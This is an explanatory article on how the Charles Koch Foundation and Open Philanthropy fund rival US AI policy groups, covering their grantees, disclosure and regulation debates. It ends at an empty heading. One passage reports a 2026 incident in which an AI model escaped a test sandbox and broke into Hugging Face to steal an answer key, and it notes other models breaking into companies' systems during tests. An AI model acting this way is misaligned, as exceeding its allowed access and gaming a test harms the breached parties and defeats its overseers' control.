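# The Charles Koch Foundation and Open Philanthropy as rival funders of AI policy work

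## The two funders and the organisations they pay for

The Charles Koch Foundation and Open Philanthropy are American grantmakers that fund many of the think tanks, university centres and fellowship programmes that advise Washington on artificial intelligence. The Charles Koch Foundation belongs to a network of organisations around the industrialist Charles Koch. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mostly distributes the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Both began with other causes, and AI policy is one item in each funder's much larger budget.

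Their grantees tend to have different concerns. Groups on the Koch side mostly favour light-touch regulation, which would allow new technology by default and deal with harms through existing law, or through narrow rules once somebody has shown the harm. Groups on the Open Philanthropy side give more weight to catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some of their researchers have backed licensing, under which a developer would need government permission before building or releasing certain models. The same groups also argue over federal preemption (whether a federal law should override state laws on AI) and export controls, the limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad, chiefly to China. Calling an organisation or person a grantee means only that they have taken a funder's money, not that the funder sets their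 views.

### The Koch bodies

Reports often use "the Koch foundation" for several bodies that do different work. The Charles Koch Foundation itself mainly funds universities and scholars. Charles Koch sits on its board and is its principal benefactor, according to InfluenceWatch's *Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation*. On its website, the foundation lists technology and innovation among its fields, along with criminal justice, free expression and foreign policy. It also says there that it does not lobby, engage in advocacy or support candidates.

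Policy groups and other nonprofits get their Koch money mainly from Stand Together Trust, whose legal name is The Seminar Network, Inc. The Trust's annual public tax return, *2024 Form 990 Public Disclosure Copy* (2025), records $132.5 million in grants and $152.8 million in contributions received. About three quarters of the contributions came from within the same network, with $63 million from the Charles Koch Charitable Fund and $50 million from the Stand Together Foundation. Some of that money may have originated with donors other than Charles Koch, since InfluenceWatch reports that hundreds of others attend the network's annual retreat and each give at least $100,000 a year.

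Americans for Prosperity does the network's campaigning and lobbying, which the Charles Koch Foundation says it stays out of. A sentence such as "the Koch foundation lobbied against the bill" therefore probably names the wrong organisation.

The Koch network reorganised under the Stand Together label in 2019, according to DeSmog's *Stand Together*, and several of its bodies now have names that differ by a single word. The Charles Koch Institute (2022) gave its trading name as Stand Together Fellowships in its return for 2021. It is separate from Stand Together Trust, but the two are easily confused because spending seems to have moved from the Institute to the Trust. SourceWatch, a wiki critical of the network, puts the Institute's spending at $54.1 million in 2021 and $4.7 million in 2022 on its page *Stand Together Fellowships*. Over the same two years, the Trust's expenses rose from $60.6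 million to $124.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Stand Together Trust*, and they reached $158.7 million in 2024.

The Charles Koch Foundation describes Stand Together as a community of independent organisations, but Stand Together Trust's tax return suggests closer ties. It lists the foundation as a related organisation and names Stand Together Fellowships, in abbreviated form, as the body that directly controls the foundation. Although these organisations are separate legal entities with different jobs, it is fair to call them one network.

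The Koch organisations treated AI as one more case of technology regulation, so it is hard to say when their work on it began. Their general view of regulation is much older than current AI systems. Stand Together Trust credits Charles Koch with the view that a top-down, one-size-fits-all approach stops people innovating and holds back progress, and anyone who believes that about business or schools will probably believe it about software. By 2019 and 2020 the foundation was paying for work close to AI. Charles Koch Foundation's *Major Grant Agreements* includes a University of Florida initiative on digital markets, a New York University centre on how information flows online and a University of Nebraska centre on law and technology. Staff also continued working on the subject elsewhere. Neil Chilson worked on reducing barriers to innovation at the Charles Koch Institute and is now head of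 AI policy at the Abundance Institute, according to International Center for Law & Economics' *Neil Chilson*.

### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

Open Philanthropy began as GiveWell Labs, a joint project of Good Ventures and GiveWell to look into any cause, anywhere, that seemed unusually promising. Moskovitz and Tuna were launching Good Ventures, their foundation, in 2011 when they went for advice to GiveWell, which researches the effectiveness of charities. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the project became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated fully from GiveWell in 2017, and had directed more than $4 billion by mid-2025.

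Good Ventures has the money, and Open Philanthropy's staff choose the causes, investigate applicants and recommend grants. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says the organisation worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history.

Open Philanthropy began to consider catastrophic risks in 2013. Staff picked causes by asking whether a problem was important, neglected by other funders and tractable, and AI risk was certainly neglected at the time. Many of the founders and early staff also sympathised with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Part of that movement gives priority to catastrophic risks from AI. Alexander Berger, the chief executive since 2023, had come to work on global health and was at first sceptical of the AI focus, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated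 OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, which summarises an interview he gave to Semafor. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million for safety work. Shortly afterwards, it made its big move into Washington with a new research centre at Georgetown University.

Open Philanthropy changed its name in November 2025 partly because of donors. It had begun to run funds that others could join, including the Lead Exposure Action Fund, with over $125 million, and the Abundance & Growth Fund, with over $120 million, but outsiders still treated it and Good Ventures as the same thing. They were largely right. TNW wrote in 2026 that the organisation had given out about $7 billion since 2014, overwhelmingly from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune.

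A more consequential change for AI policy followed in July 2026, when Coefficient Giving split the work between two teams. Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, took charge of US AI policy, government relations and the Abundance & Growth Fund (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). Luke Muehlhauser, who previously ran the US portfolio, leads the other team, renamed AI Governance & International Policy. His team may still make some US grants for now, though the organisation hopes Watney will eventually take over all of them.

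The same manager oversees the organisation's work on AI and its work for the abundance movement, a cross-party effort to remove barriers to building housing, energy, infrastructure and new technology. The Abundance Institute, on the Koch side, is a separate organisation despite its name.

### Whom Open Philanthropy pays

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is the largest of the Washington grantees. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). The article described the centre as almost entirely dependent on Open Philanthropy. CSET confirmed that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor and said the centre kept full discretion over its research and recommendations.

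Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation, a much older think tank, $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on potential risks from advanced AI, and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Only the smaller grant had AI as its stated purpose, though people sometimes count both as AI money. The subjects overlap, since one fear about AI is that it will help somebody build a biological weapon. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. He had previously been CSET's founding director, so a good part of Open Philanthropy's policy money has gone to institutions he has led.

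The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays for people rather than papers, covering the salaries of fellows who work in Senate offices, on congressional committees, in federal departments and at think tanks. The argument is that a government needs staff who understand the technology to carry out its tasks well, an ability known as state capacity. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows. Politico wrote that the funder "effectively created" Horizon. But Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that Horizon's founders ran the fellowship as consultants until they had their own legal entity, and that Open Philanthropy took no active role in screening, training or placing fellows.

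The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence and foreign policy think tank, has received several grants for work on the dangers of advanced AI. One, in 2020, went to its researcher Paul Scharre. Politico did not report the amounts. RAND and CNAS have also taken money from the Charles Koch Institute. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a younger think tank that works only on AI, received $11.5 million over two years in April 2025.

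Open Philanthropy also funds policy work outside Washington. It recommended about $5.4 million over four years for a technical AI governance programme at the University of Oxford, to support students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. Grants for technical safety research are separate and can be larger than most of the policy grants. In November 2025, for example, Coefficient Giving awarded $36.6 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their developers.

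### Whom the Koch bodies pay

Five organisations are most often named as the Koch side of the AI debate, and the evidence on them is much patchier. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University is a long-standing free-market research centre. Chris Koopman helped launch the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University in 2018 and later founded the Abundance Institute, a team of 12 that began with AI and energy, according to the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*. The R Street Institute and the Foundation for American Innovation are right-of-centre think tanks in Washington with technology programmes.

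Funding amounts are available from wikis and aggregators that compile tax filings. SourceWatch covers the Charles Koch Institute, Grantable's *Charles Koch Foundation* covers the foundation, and Kindora's *About Stand Together Chamber of Commerce* covers another Koch body that also makes grants.

| Recipient | Koch body and year | Amount | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | Charles Koch Institute, 2020 | $491,000 | None given | SourceWatch |
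| R Street Institute | Charles Koch Institute, 2021 | $436,000 | None given | SourceWatch |
| R Street Institute | Stand Together Chamber of Commerce, 2024 | $100,000 | General operating support | Kindora |
| Center for Growth and Opportunity | Charles Koch Institute, 2020 and 2021 | $8,000 each year | None given | SourceWatch |
| Utah State University | Charles Koch Foundation, 2024 | $2.5 million | None given | Grantable |
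| George Mason University | Charles Koch Foundation, 2024 | $23.7 million | None given | Grantable |

None of these rows mentions AI. The two largest figures are for universities, and Grantable does not show how the money was divided within either one. Mercatus may have received most of the $23.7 million or very little of it, and the same goes for the Center for Growth and Opportunity and the $2.5 million.

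The $8,000 grants look like placement stipends and are almost certainly not policy funding. SourceWatch lists the same sum for dozens of local newsrooms and small charities, many of which hosted the Institute's interns and journalism fellows, and the Center for Growth and Opportunity was one of the internship partners. R Street's grant from the Institute also dropped to $8,000 in 2022, but the Institute's spending collapsed that year while the Trust's doubled, so the drop is weak evidence of how much R Street was getting from the network as a whole.

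The table has no Koch figure for the Abundance Institute or the Foundation for American Innovation because none has been confirmed. Neither is in SourceWatch's lists, which end in 2022. Any grant that Stand Together Trust made to them in 2024 would be in the schedule attached to its return, along with about 220 other recipients. But even an exact amount might not show how much paid for work on AI, because the schedule uses the label "General Operating" for grants as different as $80,000 to the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, and $6.1 million to a free-speech group. The return also records $4.5 million put into a partnership called Trust Ventures AI Fund LP, but that is an investment and shouldn't be counted as support for policy work.

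### What each funder discloses

Open Philanthropy usually published a short entry for each grant, giving the recipient, amount, period and purpose. This was largely voluntary, since the requirement to file public returns applies to tax-exempt organisations and Open Philanthropy operated as a limited liability company from 2017. It acknowledges that it has become less open over time. In its early years it published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, a practice that Coefficient Giving now says "didn't scale well". Since November 2025 each of its funds has listed its own "featured grants", replacing one central database. "Featured" implies that these lists are selective, which would make them much less useful for working out a total.

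The Charles Koch Foundation is more open than Open Philanthropy in one respect. It posts the contracts for its major multi-year university grants, so readers can check what the foundation may and may not ask of a professor. But the page has only about three dozen agreements, dated 2016 to 2022, and none for Mercatus or Utah State. Stand Together Trust offers its tax return. The machine-readable version, which researchers would use to add up grants across many funders, puts all the Trust's domestic grants to organisations on a single line. Siviq's *The Seminar Network Inc* shows one recipient, "See Attached", with $131,967,634 for "Various" purposes.

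Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET, RAND, Horizon and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, excluding biosecurity, total about $117 million between 2019 and 2025. That is a rough minimum for its spending on AI policy, though CSET also works on other technologies. The equivalent Koch figure, counting only grants with AI as their stated purpose, would be zero, an absurd estimate of what the network spends on the subject. General support lets a think tank decide how much to put into AI, and the funder's books don't record that share.

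Using the overall budgets instead makes the comparison worse. Coefficient Giving expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, but about half of that is for global health charities that GiveWell recommends. The Trust's $132.5 million covers school choice and free speech as well as technology, and adding up the Koch bodies' totals would count twice the $113 million that two of them passed to the Trust. The figures also cover different periods. An Open Philanthropy grant often covers several years, while a tax return covers one. The Trust signed its return for 2024 on 17 November 2025, and on that schedule its grants for 2026 will not be public until late 2027.

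## What each side's grantees argue about regulating AI

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. Americans for Prosperity, the Abundance Institute, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Institute for Progress all dated their answers 14 or 15 March, which makes the two sides unusually easy to compare. The arguments are those of the people who signed them. Chilson and Smith (2025) wrote *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* on the Abundance Institute's letterhead but said that their views were not necessarily the institute's, so attributing them to Charles Koch would be a stretch.

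### The case for light-touch regulation

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, has spent much of his career arguing for "permissionless innovation". In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he describes this as the freedom to create things without getting approval first. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach.

The argument relies heavily on benefits that nobody sees. A harmful product has victims and usually leads to hearings, but when a rule deters someone from building a useful product, nobody knows what they missed. Voters therefore blame officials for accidents and hardly ever for delays. Faith Burns and James Czerniawski use nuclear power as their example in Americans for Prosperity's *AI Action Plan Comments* (2025). They say that the United States has licensed only one new reactor through to completion in the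 nearly 50 years since it set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Regulation probably doesn't deserve all the blame, since reactors also ran over budget and had to compete with cheap gas. To correct for voters' bias, Chilson and Smith would put every proposed federal AI rule through a cost-benefit test that includes the useful applications the rule might delay or prevent.

They also think existing law covers many of the harms people worry about. In testimony to a House subcommittee in March 2024, Thierer counted 436 federal departments and pointed out that agencies can already recall products, pursue deceptive practices and enforce civil rights law. He would have them judge an AI system by what it does rather than how its developer built it. Chilson and Smith compare a model to general-purpose software, which they say poses no risk to consumers until someone puts it to use. Because the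 developer can't foresee every use, they would put liability on the deployer, the business that builds a product on the model. They cite New York's deepfake law, which targets people who make and distribute harmful images, not the makers of image generators.

But Chilson and Smith also want the law to give developers new protections. They suggest a statute limiting developers' liability for damage that third parties do with their models, and a "safe harbor" exempting developers from other rules if they follow a set of light practices.

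Licences and paperwork also tend to protect large companies from start-ups, which don't have billions in revenue to cover lawyers and auditors. Thierer (2025) quotes the line "paperwork favors the powerful" in later testimony, and Chilson and Smith expect lawsuits to burden small and open-source developers in the same way. This argument seems right about licensing in general and about broad laws such as Colorado's, which covers both developers and deployers. It is much less convincing against a rule that applies only to the few companies training frontier models, because most of their potential competitors would be exempt.

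Both organisations' favourite precedent is the internet of the 1990s, which Congress and the Clinton administration left mostly unregulated. Thierer notes that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American. The United States also had more venture capital and a single large domestic market, so it's hard to know how much of that success came from light regulation.

### The case for safety rules

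Dealing with harm after it happens works well if courts can find who caused it and the victims can recover. RAND's Jason Matheny was worried about cases where neither is likely. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) told senators that he lay awake over AI's use in developing cyber weapons and bioweapons "for which we don't have reliable defenses". He thought an adversary would most likely get this capability by stealing an American model or building one with American technology. Liability for deployers would not deter a thief or a foreign government, and damages could not undo a pandemic.

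Developers also don't bear the full cost of a disaster, because a company can lose at most what it is worth and the public bears the rest. Even a well-meaning company therefore has reason to spend less on safety than everyone else would want. Competition makes this worse if caution means releasing a model after a rival does. Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, observed that commercial firms were driving the technology and often sat outside the government's national security frameworks.

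Matheny added that the expertise needed to assess AI was concentrated in those same firms, and that the technology was moving faster than policy. This is the argument for giving the government information early, since officials who learn what a model can do only after its release may have no time to patch software, warn hospitals or decide whether a new rule is necessary. The argument is fairly modest, because someone can want the government to see test results without wanting it to decide who may build a model.

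In testimony to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023, RAND's Jeff Alstott argued that the United States could oversee AI without losing its lead. He said oversight would make American products safer and more reliable, and so strengthen competitiveness. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) made a similar argument to the Trump administration. The response's main themes were trust in American AI, denying advantages to adversaries and preparing to adapt as the technology changes.

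The argument was weakest on evidence in 2023, because most of the catastrophic scenarios were forecasts. A person who thought them very unlikely could accept every step and still oppose costly rules.

### From licences to reports

Matheny called for a licensing regime in April 2023, according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023). A month later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed licensing at a Senate hearing. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, responded that the hearing had shown the importance of a useful regulatory regime informed by lessons from social media (CNAS 2023).

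Other proposals were already less drastic. CNAS's *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (2023), sent that July, recommended safety research, risk assessments and evaluations around a model's release, and a role for regulators. The first of Alstott's six proposed federal actions concerned the large computing clusters that could train powerful models. Dewey Murdick of CSET, the Georgetown centre, testified at the same hearing, and his colleagues Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase later argued for an incident-reporting system that would combine mandatory, voluntary and public reports so that regulators could learn from failures, as they do in aviation.

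President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report what they were doing, but not to get permission first. Licensing was losing support in Congress by then, and in April 2024 Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House AI task force, called it "the wrong path". California's legislature passed SB 1047 that year to regulate frontier models directly. Americans for Prosperity called the bill extraordinarily bad, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

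Narrower rules did better. In 2025, California and New York passed laws requiring developers of large models to have protocols for preventing catastrophes such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack. Illinois legislators then added an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies (Fortune, *Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, 2026). President Trump also moved partly in this direction. His June 2026 order asks developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, 2026), but sharing is voluntary.

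Neither side was fully united on these questions. Thierer wants the federal standards agency, NIST, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to oversee the safety and security of frontier models, and says Congress could give them more authority and money to do so. Chilson and Smith wanted to rename that centre's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, and fold it back into NIST's general structure, because they thought elected officials should make controversial policy decisions. Thierer is closer to the safety researchers on this point than to the Abundance Institute. On the other side, the Institute for Progress (2025), which Caleb Watney co-founded, began its comment with the prospect of a new age of scientific discovery and economic growth, whereas Matheny had begun with weapons.

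### Who has to prove what

Thierer's main complaint about Biden's order was that it treated AI services as "guilty until proven innocent". He thinks the government should have to show a real harm before it restricts anyone. For a small class of models, the safety researchers would put the burden on the developer instead, who would have to show before release that it had looked for dangerous capabilities. Thierer's rule is clearly better if the worst outcome is a bad hiring algorithm, but if it is an engineered pandemic, the government might not have proof of harm until the pandemic had started.

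Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out. A year later he told Politico that being scared of frontier models was not enough to legislate on, and that somebody would first have to show him the specific danger a law was supposed to prevent. That did not make him a convert to light-touch regulation. He told a reporter for Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) that he was still concerned about existential risk. He was also working on a provision to keep a human involved in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

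By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had given a model a cybersecurity test inside a sandbox, a sealed environment that was supposed to have no internet access. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) reports that the model determined that the quickest way to pass was to find the answers online. It got out, took tens of thousands of actions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get the answer key. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Lieu found the OpenAI case more worrying because the model had no malice and was only trying to finish its test. He expects adequate guardrails to get harder to build as models get smarter.

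These incidents answer much of Lieu's 2024 question. They also count against the idea that a model is harmless until it is deployed, since the break-ins happened before release, during the developers' own tests. A rule that covers only consumer products would have missed them. A defender of light-touch regulation can reply that computer-crime and liability law apply to an AI company that breaks into another company, whatever stage its product has reached. The developer was also the user in these cases, so even Chilson and Smith's liability rule might hold it responsible. Nobody died, and while the cases are strong evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of capable models, they are much weaker evidence about pandemics.

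Lieu concluded that the government needed a power it could use quickly. He and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in late July 2026. It would require frontier companies to keep the ability to slow or shut off their most powerful systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or, as a last resort, a shutdown. Companies would still build models without seeking permission, and the government would have to identify a catastrophic risk before giving an order, which seems a reasonable way to divide the burden of proof.

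Lieu's best evidence for a new law is an episode from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to get Anthropic's two most powerful models taken offline over cybersecurity fears. He describes this as improvising with a trade tool that nobody had designed for AI emergencies. The episode also shows that existing law can be quite forceful.

The bill leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Lieu concedes in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that these models are a difficult problem, because a company can't fix a model once other people have copies. For someone worried about irreversible harm, that is a reason to test models before release. Burns and Czerniawski think restricting open-source AI would needlessly damage American competitiveness and invite a First Amendment challenge.

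### The Defense Production Act

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. The order required companies developing certain powerful models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their security, who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

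Americans for Prosperity's affiliated foundation requested the government's records on this decision in November 2023 and sued for them two months later. Americans for Prosperity's press release, *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024), says of AI, "It is a reality, not an emergency." Congress wrote the Act to help the government prioritise contracts and redirect supply chains in a war or emergency. Czerniawski argued in a post for Americans for Prosperity (2024) that applying it to a whole industry in peacetime let the president sidestep Congress.

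The Commerce Department gave its fullest reply in September 2024, when it proposed making the reports quarterly. Its notice in the Federal Register (2024) relies on a part of the Act that lets the president obtain information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The department reasoned that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and security software were already using AI models, so it needed to know who was building the most capable ones, whether those models were reliable, how easily an attacker could disable them and what an enemy could do with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), compares the proposed rule to the bureau's long-standing surveys of defence industries.

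The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked the department to withdraw the proposal, arguing that indefinite reporting would deter innovation and put trade secrets at risk. It also repeated the claim that AI was not an emergency, which is probably the weakest part of its case. The best evidence against that claim comes from Mehra (2025), a critic of the order, whose Mercatus Center brief *Executive Orders on AI* quotes the Act as covering defence needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency".

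Ashley Mehra still thinks that Biden exceeded the law. Presidents have used the Act to get goods such as minerals, ventilators and vaccines produced, and she argues that disclosure rules aimed partly at fraud, discrimination and the labelling of AI content have little to do with production. This is a better objection, because the power to gather information looks broad enough for a survey of who is building what, but less obviously covers permanent safety reporting. Unlike Americans for Prosperity, Mehra also explains how a president can and should use the Act for AI. She criticises both Trump's use of it to keep meat-processing plants open and Biden's use of it for baby formula.

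The foundation's lawsuit was about records, so it could not have settled the question. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The Act then came up again, this time as a way to override a company's safety restrictions. According to Anthropic's lawsuit, as described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's groundbreaking lawsuit challenges the government's power to punish AI safety decisions*, the Department of War threatened to use the Act to make the company hand over its model, Claude, after it refused to remove guardrails against autonomous lethal warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Compelling a company to supply the military is closer to the Act's original purpose than asking for test results, but it is also much more coercive.

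### Federal preemption

Burns and Czerniawski counted over 800 state proposals on AI by mid-March 2025, or about 11 a day. Most bills never become law, so the count overstates the burden, but the worry about conflicting rules is real. Even Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed Colorado's law, warned that it would create "a complex compliance regime". Americans for Prosperity wanted a moratorium that would give Congress and regulators a "learning period". It modeled the moratorium on the 1998 law restricting taxes on the internet, which Congress made permanent in 2016, so the learning period could become permanent too.

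Republicans tried to attach a ten-year freeze on state AI laws to the budget bill in the summer of 2025, but the Senate rejected it 99–1. A later attempt to add a freeze to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks*. Representative Ted Lieu of California agreed that a patchwork of state laws was "not ideal" but said Congress could not replace it with nothing.

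Thierer answered that objection more fully than most supporters of the freeze. In his September 2025 testimony, he proposed that Congress override state rules on frontier models and on bias audits of AI systems, but let states keep their general laws against harmful uses. He argued that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence needed to judge frontier risks. A safety researcher could accept that argument if the federal overseer were in place before Congress overrode the state laws.

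In December 2025 Trump tried to bypass Congress with an executive order. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered objectionable, and he threatened some states' broadband funding. Chilson and Smith had recommended very similar steps in their March comment, including federal support for lawsuits and conditions on the same kind of broadband money. This doesn't prove that anyone in the White House was following their comment, since technology companies were also pressing for preemption.

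The order seems to have had little effect in its first six months. By mid-June 2026 the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money under the order, Fortune reported, and state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before. A bipartisan draft House bill that month would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Prominent members of both parties attacked it within days.

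Congress therefore still had no federal rules to replace the states' laws. Rep. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would create some. According to his office, Lieu said on 6 August 2026 that Congress needed to pass the bill that year, and he compared it to crash testing for cars. The bill differs greatly from the licensing regime that Matheny called for in 2023, because the government would step in only after a finished model turned out to be dangerous.

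## How journalists and critics have portrayed the two funders

Politico's Brendan Bordelon did much to establish the picture of rival networks competing to shape AI policy. In October 2023 he investigated the network around Open Philanthropy, and in 2024 he reported on a campaign against strict safety rules whose backers included Charles Koch. Later critics have mostly focused on one network and accused it of using policy work to make money.

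### Politico's two networks

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* was largely about Horizon, the fellowship programme that Open Philanthropy helped start. Bordelon found Horizon fellows working for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators leading work on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing for advanced AI. Others worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments.

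He also documented Open Philanthropy's close personal and financial ties to AI companies. Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, the year before Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and is a former roommate of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Fortune (2025) adds that Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He now works at Anthropic.

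The critics Bordelon interviewed went beyond these facts. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also expected licensing to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". That seems overstated, because the money came from a philanthropist with a stake in the industry rather than from the companies, and several host offices said their own staff supervised the fellows. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. His criticism is the easiest to accept because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

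Open Philanthropy's spokesman called the idea of a financial motive "misguided". He said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that rules on frontier models would burden rich companies but not start-ups. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme had no policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. RAND said its guidelines prevented funders from influencing its analysis.

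Bordelon had documents that complicate two of these replies. In August 2022 an Open Philanthropy page said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, although the same page said it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. In April 2023 RAND's Jeff Alstott emailed a licensing proposal to members of another philanthropic network, saying he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff and asking them to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the document wasn't final. The email is good evidence that Alstott was quietly promoting licensing, but he already had a detailed plan the month Open Philanthropy's AI grant arrived, so the grant probably didn't give him the idea.

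Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", which also weakens the theory that licensing was a favour to Anthropic. The theory fits OpenAI better, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported licensing.

A week after Politico's report, Matsakis (2023) described much the same network in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, written for Semafor, and put Open Philanthropy's spending on preventing harm from future AI at more than $330 million. But she also found new safety groups with other sources of money. The founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation said he was paying for it himself, and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had anonymous donors from tech and finance. Partisan retellings were cruder. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, added the label "left-wing",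 and Naked Capitalism's headline, *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), described a fellowship programme as infiltration.

Bordelon's 2024 story covered the other side, describing what he called a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta. Nvidia, smaller AI companies, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Charles Koch supported it. Its members argued that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger and that strict rules would let China take the lead from the United States. Bordelon credited them with getting important lawmakers to soften their warnings about AI.

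Koch is one name on a list of mostly corporate backers, and the 2023 investigation doesn't mention him. None of the prominent investigations presents the two foundations as rivals. Readers seem to have drawn that contrast themselves by comparing a story about Moskovitz's money with one that involves some of Koch's.

Some effective altruists thought the two stories were unfair when read together, because Bordelon treated industry lobbying as business as usual and philanthropy as strange and possibly sinister. They had a point about Horizon, since the American Association for the Advancement of Science and TechCongress also fund technology fellows in Congress, and a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay such salaries. But Bordelon described both sides as webs of influence, so the difference in treatment was smaller than they suggested. It is also reasonable to look harder at the philanthropist, because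 a senator with a Horizon fellow may not know who pays for the fellowship or what that donor has invested in, whereas a senator who meets an IBM lobbyist knows what IBM sells.

### Koch's fuel and data centres

The accusation against the Koch network is more traditional. DeSmog's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show*, published in December 2025, argues that the network's AI agenda "could ultimately profit" Koch's oil and gas business. DeSmog is a climate news site long hostile to the fossil fuel industry. Neither Americans for Prosperity nor Koch, Inc. replied to DeSmog's questions.

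Koch, Inc. owns refineries, pipelines and natural gas operations, and it said in October 2025 that its property arm was building data centres in cities such as Chicago and Atlanta. It also uses AI in its plants and led a $125 million investment in a cloud computing start-up alongside Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz. Meanwhile, Americans for Prosperity was asking the Trump administration to reduce bureaucratic delays in supplying electricity to data centres. It spent $20 million campaigning for Trump's 2025 budget law, which cut tax credits for clean energy and required at least 30 sales of offshore oil and gas leases.

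Koch's company would probably gain from much of what Americans for Prosperity wants, but it is harder to establish that the group wants these things for that reason. A libertarian group would oppose energy subsidies and slow permits even if its founder had made his money in software, and the network disliked regulation decades before it had data centres. Faster permits would also help solar and wind, which make up nearly 80% of planned American power projects by DeSmog's count. DeSmog reviewed strategy plans, policy documents and corporate communications, but it quotes nothing that shows anyone choosing a policy because of the profit.

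Its argument is weakest where it relies on people's careers. Dean Ball, who helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan, had been a fellow at the Mercatus Center and later joined the Foundation for American Innovation, whose supporters include Stand Together Trust. Ball said that building data centres would probably mean burning more natural gas, but plenty of people with no Koch connection would make the same forecast.

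### Moskovitz and Anthropic

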